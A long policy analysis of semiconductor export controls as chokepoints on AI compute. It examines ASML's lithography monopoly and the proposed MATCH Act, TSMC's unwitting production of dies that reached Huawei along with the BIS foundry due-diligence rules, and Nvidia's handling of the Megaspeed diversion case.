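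In 2025, ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines, up from 44 in 2024, and 279 DUV machines, according to *Financial performance* in the same annual report. The EUV buyers include TSMC, Intel and memory-chip makers such as Samsung. Two customers accounted for 38% of ASML's sales across all products. One official could track every EUV machine sold in a year, which nobody could do with dollar payments.

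### How the export control works

ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export EUV machines, certain immersion DUV machines and some other products. The United States also has direct authority over part of the business. ASML needs American licences to supply US-origin items to certain Chinese companies, and American rules limit the support that US persons can give to advanced fabs in China, even for equipment that does not come from the United States. For most other restrictions, the US government has had to persuade the Dutch government to impose them.

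The table below shows the main steps. Most dates come from ASML, Reuters and Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*.

| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocked EUV sales to China, after US pressure that began in 2018 |
| 2022 | United States | Imposed broad controls on advanced chip technology for China |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Tightened controls on more advanced DUV machines, after an agreement with Washington and Tokyo |
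| Late 2023 | Netherlands | Partly revoked a licence for two DUV models bound for China |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Extended its licence requirement to two older immersion models |
| January 2025 | Netherlands | Added certain measuring and inspection machines |
| October 2025 | United States | Extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 in a trade deal with China |
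| November 2025 | European Union | Adopted some of the Dutch controls for all member states |
| April 2026 | Members of the US Congress | Introduced the MATCH Act, which had not become law by early December |

The MATCH Act would go much further than the existing rules. Its Senate sponsor objects that allied companies still provide tools and servicing that American companies may not (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). The bill directs the Commerce Secretary to identify "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries cannot produce themselves, and bans its sale or servicing anywhere in a country of concern. It covers all immersion DUV machines, whereas ASML currently needs a licence only for the more advanced ones, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026). The bill also names five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC,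 whose factories would lose foreign equipment and technical support.

The bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). If they did not, the United States could impose its own restrictions on their companies. Lawmakers wanted to attach the bill to the annual defence bill in December 2026, but it may be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

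### What ASML can observe

ASML knows who bought each new machine and where it first went into service. Its engineers also repair and upgrade machines in customers' fabs. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's sales.

This knowledge became central to a dispute in June 2026. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. It argued that a machine so large and in need of constant servicing could hardly move or run without its knowledge. Anonymous officials said they had signs of bad faith, including exports of EUV-related equipment, but gave Bloomberg no evidence, as Gore-Langton reports.

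ASML's argument is convincing for a complete, working EUV machine, but weaker for parts. People with knowledge of a secret Chinese EUV project told Reuters that the project salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the real buyer. International banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and an auction site in China was listing older ASML machines as recently as October 2025. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, many with a second owner.

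Knowledge also leaks through former employees, whom customer screening does not cover. The project recruited former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names, and European privacy law limits how far the company can track people who have left. ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer in 2019, but he filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing.

ASML also knows little about what its customers print. A foundry runs the machine in its own building, using masks made from its clients' confidential designs, and the same machine can print phone processors one day and accelerators the next. ASML may learn through maintenance how heavily the customer uses the machine and how well it prints, but it does not learn who will buy the chips or what models the buyers will train.

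A ban on servicing DUV machines in China would probably make them break down more often and print less accurately, which is its purpose. But Chinese fabs would then turn to their own technicians or other repair firms, and ASML would know even less about where the machines are and how they are running. Clearing banks face the same trade-off when they drop a risky foreign bank and can no longer see its payments.

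### From a machine to a trained model

An EUV machine affects AI only after a long series of steps. The chipmaker has to install the machine and adjust its manufacturing process. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips takes up to six months. The chips then need packaging, servers and a data centre before a developer can start training a model.

Chip production takes six months, according to ASML. If we assume six months for installation, three for packaging and server assembly, three for data-centre work and four for training, the model would be ready 22 months after the machine arrived. A new type of machine takes longer. ASML shipped its first EXE:5200B, a more precise kind of EUV machine, in April 2025 and expects that product line to begin supporting mass production in 2027. If the fab does not exist yet, construction adds to the delay.

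One machine also serves many users. ASML's NXE:3800E can process 220 wafers an hour. If it runs 80% of the time and each wafer passes through it 20 times, it can handle about 77,000 wafers a year. At 60 large chips per wafer, that is about 4.6 million chips before defects. These are rough assumptions, and a fab needs many other machines, but they show how hard it is to aim a refusal at one user. If a developer used a few thousand accelerators for something illegal, ASML could not respond without hurting phone makers, hospitals and every other customer of the same fab.

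Controls on EUV machines can limit a country's capacity to make chips. A government that knows how many machines a country has can estimate the most chips it could produce with them, and a refusal to allow sales in 2019 still restricts Chinese production in 2026. A wrongly approved sale is hard to correct because the machine may work for decades. After delivery, the main remaining option is to withhold parts and servicing. Monitoring how people use computing power has to happen further down the supply chain, closer to the user.

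### Who steers a single supplier

ASML earned about €9.5 billion from customers in China in 2025. This was 29.1% of its revenue, down from 36.1% in 2024, and it expects the share to fall to around 20% in 2026. ASML has never sold an EUV machine in China, so its revenue there comes from DUV machines, other equipment and services.

ASML has different incentives for its two main products, EUV and DUV machines. Turning away a Chinese EUV buyer probably costs it little, because chipmakers elsewhere want the machines for the AI boom. At the end of 2025, ASML's unfilled orders of all kinds stood at €38.8 billion, more than a year's revenue. Chinese demand for DUV machines was stronger than ASML expected in 2025, while demand for cheaper kinds of chip stayed weak elsewhere, so ASML might not find another buyer for a DUV machine it could not sell to China. The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of sales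 at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* reports that ASML declined to comment on the bill. In its annual report, the company commits to following the law wherever it operates and says it tells governments about the likely effects of export controls. This is a form of lobbying, but its influence on the Dutch position is hard to measure because the government has its own reasons to defend the country's most valuable listed company.

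The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that a US bill to curb ASML's sales to China goes much too far and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). If the bill passes, his government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU. In June, Sjoerdsma had signed a declaration joining Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The Dutch have accepted many restrictions on China since 2019, so their dispute with Washington is partly about who sets the restrictions.

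The bill's American sponsors want to protect the US lead in AI and to ensure that allied companies face the same restrictions as their American rivals, Sterling reported for Reuters. The second aim is commercial as well as strategic. The big American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, and they stand to gain if foreign competitors lose an advantage there. This does not show that they shaped the bill, which would also make the limits on their own sales harder to lift.

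*Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the trade researcher Zhou Mi, who accused Washington of placing its authority above other countries' sovereignty. Beijing has its own chokepoint in rare earths, which go into magnets in ASML's machines. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths and extended the rules to foreign products that contain them. It then suspended the restrictions for a year under a trade deal in which Washington also suspended its rule on part-owned companies.

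That deal is a warning about capture by governments, because Washington had justified its rule on security grounds but used it as a bargaining chip. Relaxing the MATCH Act's bans would take another act of Congress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. That would make such trades harder, but it would also make a mistaken ban harder to undo. The Act would also weaken another safeguard, the need for Dutch consent. When an American official accuses ASML without publishing evidence, the Dutch government can demand to see the evidence before restricting the company further. A supplier controlled by only one government would not have this protection.

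### How long the monopoly can last

China has built an EUV prototype, but not a machine that can compete with ASML's. The prototype, in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, was generating EUV light by early 2025 but had not produced a working chip when Reuters described it that December. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The project's main difficulty was obtaining optics as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

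In October 2026 another Chinese developer, the start-up Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source, compared with the 1,000-watt source ASML demonstrated in 2025. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the Chinese source three to five years from mass production. A weaker source exposes fewer wafers an hour, which raises the cost of each wafer even if the light itself is good enough.

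Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. The forecast of 2030 does not necessarily contradict this view, since a prototype could print a few working chips long before anyone could run a profitable fab with it. ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from a working prototype to commercial chips. But Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that the technology works, and some of them helped to build it.

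China is closer with immersion DUV. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that it began producing its own machines in 2026. The planned output is five a year, compared with 130 from ASML (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Financial Times findings that SMIC is testing the leading model, which contains Zeiss projection lenses, even though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The newspaper also reported that Huawei is funding the suppliers and helping to get their machines into fabs.

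Critics of export controls argue that they speed up the development of such substitutes. A Chinese fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on an untested local machine. Once controls block those purchases, local toolmakers have a guaranteed customer, and the state has a stronger reason to fund them through their failures. China began aggressively recruiting overseas chip experts in 2019, the year the Dutch blocked EUV sales, which fits this argument.

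The counterargument is that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway and the controls have made it harder to achieve. Three people familiar with the Chinese effort told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed the work for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. Selling China more machines might not have slowed the copying, because the engineers in Shenzhen learn by taking ASML's equipment apart.

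Both arguments can be true, because a ban can reduce production now and increase the effort to replace the banned machine later. The evidence so far favours the controls on EUV, since the Shenzhen prototype had yet to make a chip more than six years after the Dutch blocked sales. The case for a complete ban on immersion DUV is less clear. Five machines a year would leave Chinese fabs badly short at first, but the ban would also give the makers of those machines the whole Chinese market, apart from any used equipment that still gets through.

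## TSMC and the chips that reached Huawei

An EUV machine stays in one fab for years, but the chips it helps make leave by the million. The foundry knows much more about those chips than ASML does, because it has the design file used to make the masks for each one. It can also refuse an order before making any chips. TSMC had both advantages when it made a large number of chips that ended up in Huawei's AI processors, even though American rules barred it from supplying Huawei.

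### How the chips came to light

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's accelerators. In 2020 the Commerce Department barred foundries that use American technology from shipping cutting-edge chips to Huawei, as PhoneArena recounts. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made its die, the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the Commerce Department. TSMC matched the die to a design from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and then stopped supplying that company.

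Whoever arranged the order had hidden the real end user. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo and 15 other organizations to the Entity List alongside a new rule for foundries.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number of dies at up to two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts it at more than 2.9 million. At about 60 large dies per wafer, the higher figure equals roughly 48,000 wafers. TSMC knew it was making the dies but had not established who they were for.

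In April 2025 the South China Morning Post carried a Reuters report that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation, according to two people familiar with it. The department had not imposed a penalty at that point. TechSpot notes that fines can reach twice the value of the offending transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million. It describes TSMC's involvement as apparently inadvertent.

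A fine on TSMC would also serve as a warning to fewer companies than the Bank of Boston's fine did, because very few other foundries are in a similar position.

TechInsights had no legal duty to look for Huawei's supplier. It found the die by opening the finished product, while everyone who had a duty relied on paperwork. The Danske employee likewise made an independent check by looking up a customer in a British company register.

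### What the design file did not reveal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, explains why a foundry can hold the complete design of a chip and still misjudge it. The contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file. Designers have good reason to insist on this, since the same foundry often works for their competitors, but the restriction also lets the foundry avoid learning what it is making.

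Even a foundry that is allowed to inspect the design file will find it hard to judge how powerful the chip is. If another company does the packaging, the finished part may combine the die with memory and other dies that the foundry never sees. In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which this guidance did not cover, could also exceed the performance threshold for export controls.

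No design file records who will buy the chip. TSMC dealt with Sophgo, just as an American clearing bank deals with a bank in Ghana rather than with the importer making the payment.

TSMC had some warning signs. It had manufactured the original Ascend 910 for Huawei before the ban, and Sophgo's chip closely resembled it, as Tom's Hardware reports. The best evidence of a problem may therefore have been in TSMC's own archive, if its contracts allowed the comparison. Sophgo also specialised in AI chips for particular tasks such as video analysis, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, so a very large order for a data-centre die did not obviously fit its business.

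The size of Sophgo's order is less damning than it looks in hindsight, and much easier to explain than the chip's resemblance to Huawei's earlier one. Sophgo reportedly shared a founder with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines and relies on TSMC's advanced processes. Large orders from people in that business would not have seemed strange, and heise wrote that it would be surprising if they had risked their access to TSMC to help Huawei.

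### The rule of January 2025

BIS published the Foundry Due Diligence Rule on 16 January 2025 and required companies to comply from 31 January. Under the rule, a foundry must assume that an advanced chip is controlled, and the customer's word alone isn't enough to overturn that assumption.

The controls measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, which puts it in the most tightly controlled category. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also belongs there if it has a TPP of at least 5.92 per square millimetre of die.

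For each order, the foundry works through these steps:

1. It checks the manufacturing process. If a logic chip uses the 16/14-nanometre generation or anything newer, or transistors that are not flat, the foundry must presume that the chip is in the top category and meant for data centres. A phone processor and an accelerator both start here.
2. It checks the designer. A data sheet showing that the chip is below the thresholds overcomes the presumption, but only if the designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Boeing. An authorized designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on one of two American lists of partners, has no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agrees to give the foundry information for BIS.
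3. If the designer has neither status, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and attest that the finished part has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
4. Alternatively, one of 24 approved packaging and test companies can do the packaging and make the same attestation.
5. If none of this works, the foundry must treat the chip as controlled and follow the licence requirements.

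The presumption about data centres is important because, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff points out, the top category otherwise leaves out many chips that are not designed or marketed for them. The 30-billion limit also rises for parts without high-bandwidth memory, to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text gives no higher figure for 2028.)

Foundries can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. A 100-square-millimetre die on a process that fits 90 million per square millimetre counts as 9 billion transistors, even if the designer left part of it empty. If the estimate is over the limit, the foundry may get a closer count from the design file.

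Each quarter, foundries must also tell BIS what controlled or presumed-controlled chips they sold to each authorized designer, and in what quantity. They attach a know-your-customer form with 21 questions, which include whether the customer lacks a website, whether the order is too large for a business of its size, and whether the stated use is inconsistent with what the customer does. If any answer is yes, the foundry must resolve the matter before going ahead.

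BIS gave foundries the reporting duty because few of them can make such chips, and they can help verify a much larger number of designers and packaging companies. The rule relies on the argument that private enforcement works better with fewer firms. That argument is persuasive for physical facts such as the process and die area, which a foundry knows better than anyone, but weaker for ownership, where TSMC has to rely on the same company registers as everybody else.

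The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo order. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorized designer, so TSMC could not have relied on Sophgo's own data sheet. Sophgo would have needed an attestation that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, which is hard to obtain for a large data-centre die. TSMC could have blocked the order, or at least sent it to BIS for a licence, without suspecting Huawei's involvement.

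### What changed on 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mainly restricts data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but it also narrows the foundry rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the options for a chip designer without approved or authorized status now depend on where it is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

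In the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that attestations by foundries and packaging companies no longer help some designers overcome the presumption. The change affects designers that are based, or have a parent based, in countries on three American lists of security concerns, which include China and Russia. It also applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. All these designers can now overcome the presumption only through their own status.

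The November rule also changed the licence requirement behind the presumption. Since January 2025, a wider rule that BIS never enforced had required a licence for chips in the top category for every destination. The November rule formally removed that worldwide requirement and kept or added licence requirements for the countries on the three lists and the five new ones.

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS wrote at most part of it. Like the January 2025 rule, the new rule took effect before the public could comment, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to do so. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the "interim final"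 label lets the Commerce Department skip much of the usual procedure. Van Loo's concern about accountability seems well founded here, since a designer in Singapore can lose access to a foundry in Taiwan because of a decision in Washington that it had no chance to contest.

### One order under both versions

Suppose a company in Singapore with 40 employees designs a chip that lets car-park cameras read number plates. It orders 20,000 from a foundry in Taiwan on a 7-nanometre process. The die measures 100 square millimetres, counts as having 9 billion transistors and has no high-bandwidth memory. It performs 40 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 320, one fifteenth of the 4,800 threshold. An approved packaging company in Malaysia will finish the chips.

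Under the January 2025 version, the 7-nanometre process triggers the presumption. The foundry cannot accept the designer's data sheet, because the designer is not on the approved list and Singapore is not on the lists of partner countries that would allow the designer to be authorized. The foundry is not packaging the chip either, but the Malaysian company can attest that the finished part has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the foundry can then ship without a licence.

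Since 19 November 2026, that attestation has no longer overcome the presumption. Either the designer must become approved, or the foundry must apply for a licence to send a car-park chip to Malaysia. The table compares this designer with two others that order the same chip.

| Designer | January 2025 version | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In Singapore, with local owners | The packaging company's attestation is enough | The designer needs approval, or the foundry needs a licence |
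| In Singapore, with a parent in Shanghai | The packaging company's attestation is enough | The designer cannot get approval, so the foundry needs a licence |
| In South Korea, with local owners | The packaging company's attestation is enough, or the designer's data sheet if it is authorized | The same |

The new version closes a gap, because a transistor count doesn't indicate who will use the chip. It also makes the foundry's decision depend more on ownership, which is easier to disguise than die size. A front company that passes as Korean keeps both options in the last row, while an honest company in Singapore loses its only one.

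### A presumption and a risk rating

A foundry that has no evidence either way must treat a chip as controlled, whereas a bank lets a payment through if nothing looks wrong. Under the FATF's standards, the bank rates each customer's risk and checks riskier customers more closely, but it doesn't presume that a new customer is a launderer.

The two systems also make opposite mistakes. Danske's Estonian branch kept its access to dollars for years, helped by its own assurances. The foundry rule expressly rejects such assurances from unvetted customers, so its mistakes will more often be delays to harmless chips that need a licence.

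A presumption of guilt would not work for dollar payments, because there are far too many of them and no measurement can show that money is clean. Advanced chips are different because few foundries make them, each design takes months to reach production, and counting transistors is enough to decide most cases. Having so few foundries therefore makes a stricter duty practical, but only where the rule depends on something the foundry or packaging company can measure.

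The know-your-customer form is the part of the foundry rule that most resembles banking. Two of its questions, about the size of the order and the nature of the business, would have been useful to ask about Sophgo. But foundries complete the form for authorized designers, which come from partner countries, so it doesn't cover Chinese companies like Sophgo.

### The burden on small designers

BIS expected the January 2025 rule to produce 375 more licence applications a year. It also expected 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. When it later extended a deadline, it allowed 38 hours for 75 more of the requests designers use to seek approval, or about half an hour each.

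Those estimates seem far too low for a small company. An applicant for approved status has to describe its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, any ties to governments or armed forces, and the advanced chips it expects to design, with their uses. It also has to agree to inspections by American officials and show how it will keep records. Nvidia has staff for this, but the car-park company might have to take an engineer away from chip design.

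Approval also favours established companies. When BIS and other agencies chose the first 33 designers, they considered whether each had a long history of buying advanced chips and how much it traded in them. These are sensible signs of reliability, but a start-up can't show either. The rule could therefore protect the 33 companies from smaller rivals, although there is no public evidence that they asked for it.

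Authorized designers can also lose their status while waiting for a decision. They originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. After that date, a designer stays authorized for only 180 days from the day it applies. If BIS takes longer, a designer in Germany or Japan can no longer use its own data sheet and has to rely on an attestation about the finished chip, an option no longer open to a designer in Singapore.

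The industry had raised more technical objections long before the November change. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which the association considered unlikely to be used to train AI models. It suggested that the exemption could exclude small dies with fast memory or connections to other dies if BIS was worried about them. The car-park chip, which has 9 billion transistors, would have qualified for the exemption.

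The association also wanted relief for shared prototype wafers, which let several designers split the cost of a first trial. A typical batch holds a few hundred dies of each design, and the association suggested a ceiling of 600 dies or ten wafers per user. The request seems reasonable, because a few hundred test dies aren't enough to equip a data centre, and a small designer that can't afford a prototype will never get as far as a product.

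Another objection was that the foundry sometimes needs the packaging company's attestation before it ships the wafer, when there is no finished part to examine. The packaging company then has to attest to a plan, which weakens a check valued mainly because someone other than the designer has counted the transistors.

The association represents almost the entire American chip industry by revenue, so it has an interest in lighter rules. It also warned that foreign suppliers would take the business that American companies lose, which is a standard argument against export controls and hard to test. Its complaints about prototypes and attestations are easier to accept because they describe specific steps in production.

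Foundries and packaging companies in allied countries also bear some of the burden. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, and there is reportedly concern that the November change will hurt them. Small designers without approved status were the main users of the attestations that BIS has now restricted.

### How far Chinese foundries can replace TSMC

SMIC, China's largest foundry, had shown by the summer of 2023 that it could make an advanced phone processor for Huawei without EUV machines. Making accelerators in quantity has been much harder. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C.

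A 910C combines two dies, while a 910B has one. If the rest of the output needed one die each, the two years together required about 2 million dies:

507,000 + 152,000 + (2 × 653,000) = 1,965,000

SemiAnalysis's estimate of more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC would cover that, with plenty to spare for dies that failed during packaging. The lower estimate of two million would only just cover it. Some of the processors did contain SMIC's dies, but SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei relied mainly on its TSMC stock in both years while SMIC increased production. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights later took apart several samples of the 910C and again concluded that TSMC had made the dies.

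Much of Huawei's 28% share of the Chinese accelerator market in 2025 probably depended on dies that TSMC had made, so the share is weaker evidence than it first appeared that rivals soon replace the supply a chokepoint cuts off. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's stock of these dies to run out, after which its output would depend on how many good dies SMIC could make with DUV machines.

Memory is another limit. The same 910C samples contained an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, and TechInsights found components from Samsung and SK Hynix in them. Even if SMIC matched TSMC in die production, Huawei would still need a Chinese supplier of high-bandwidth memory to build an Ascend processor without foreign parts.

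## Nvidia, its server makers and Megaspeed

A foundry has little trouble with Nvidia under the due diligence rule, because Nvidia is an approved designer and its largest chips are clearly accelerators. Enforcement is harder after production, as the accelerators pass to other companies. Nvidia has roughly 86% of the accelerator market, so it could in principle check most of that market by checking its own customers, but it sells largely to computer makers, which resell the chips.

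Google and Amazon have developed their own accelerators, mainly for their own data centres. Outside customers rent them there, so there is no shipment to check. Huawei, Nvidia's main rival in China, answers to the Chinese government rather than the US government. Nvidia's chips are still the most worth smuggling because so much software depends on CUDA.

### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed a "very complicated" supply chain for the smuggling of the company's chips when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He said Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' components and sell the finished machines to data centres or cloud providers.

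Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 500 servers, each with eight accelerators, from a computer maker, perhaps through a local reseller. Nvidia bills the computer maker and, unless it asks, may learn only that a regular customer has bought another 4,000 accelerators. The computer maker knows the delivery address, and the reseller knows who paid. Once the servers are running, only the cloud company knows who is using them.

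Nvidia can choose to check further along this route. It reviewed Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, as a prospective customer, and its staff later visited Megaspeed's data centres. But a visit shows only where the servers are that day, and the customer has to allow it. Nvidia does not routinely do even this much checking. Evans (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where its H200 accelerators had ended up, even though the US government had licensed the sales.

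### The Megaspeed case

In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the Justice and Commerce Departments said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export-control violations, after its monitoring for diverted semiconductors picked up suspicious activity (Department of Justice, 2026). Nvidia counsel Teter testified that US authorities sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*, 2026).

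In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

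Huang told senators that Nvidia grew suspicious during a site visit, when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers that were still boxed. Nvidia calls its block on Megaspeed voluntary. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and, by Nvidia's account, was not the subject of an "is informed" letter either. But the block came a month after the government's request for records, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia would have acted unprompted.

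Even the date of the block is uncertain. Teter testified that he ordered it in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority. Nvidia and the two federal departments date it to June. If October is correct, Nvidia could have kept selling to Megaspeed for four months after the inspection.

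BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the June 2025 block. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item subject to US export rules, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any diversion had occurred.

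Congress took up the case a week later. Two House committees questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and Teter the next day, and the Senate committee questioned Huang in public on 3 December. (Huang had resigned in November after news of an affair with Alice Huang, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later.)

Huang said in his prepared statement to the House that Nvidia had complied with export law and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had accepted by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Huang told the Senate that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that when Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier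 denials, he answered that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

Nvidia and the government now agree that diversion happens, but diversion by Megaspeed remains an allegation. The company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of it, and in November 2026 that it takes its duties under American export law "extremely seriously". Both statements appear in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026). Investigations in the United States and Singapore were continuing when *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported the listing. No charges were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

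Nobody has shown that Nvidia broke the law. Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* that the department has subpoenaed the company, but as a witness.

### What Nvidia asked its customer

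Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed before accepting it as a customer. Teter testified that Megaspeed's lack of revenue and its ownership structure raised no concerns at that stage, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). Revenue and ownership are two of the most basic points in a bank's know-your-customer checks.

A lack of revenue can have an innocent explanation. A new cloud company has to buy its accelerators before it can rent them out, so it pays with money from investors or lenders. Refusing every such company would keep newcomers out of the cloud market. A seller could instead ask who provided the money, who has agreed to rent the computing power, and whether the data centre has enough electricity for the order. These questions would be easy for a real start-up to answer and would force a front company to invent much more.

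Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen it as a sign of smuggling if the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, could not be confirmed. In a data centre with thousands of accelerators, a gap of 50 could be a clerical error. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, 50 chips would be worth $2 million. By comparison, American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they don't have to decide whether anything is wrong before doing so. Nvidia had no comparable threshold, so Teter had to judge each gap himself.

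Responsibility inside Nvidia was also unclear. Huang testified that he relied on Teter for export compliance, customer checks and dealings with the government, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. Teter says he told Huang about the block "right away", but Huang testified that he learned of it "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026).

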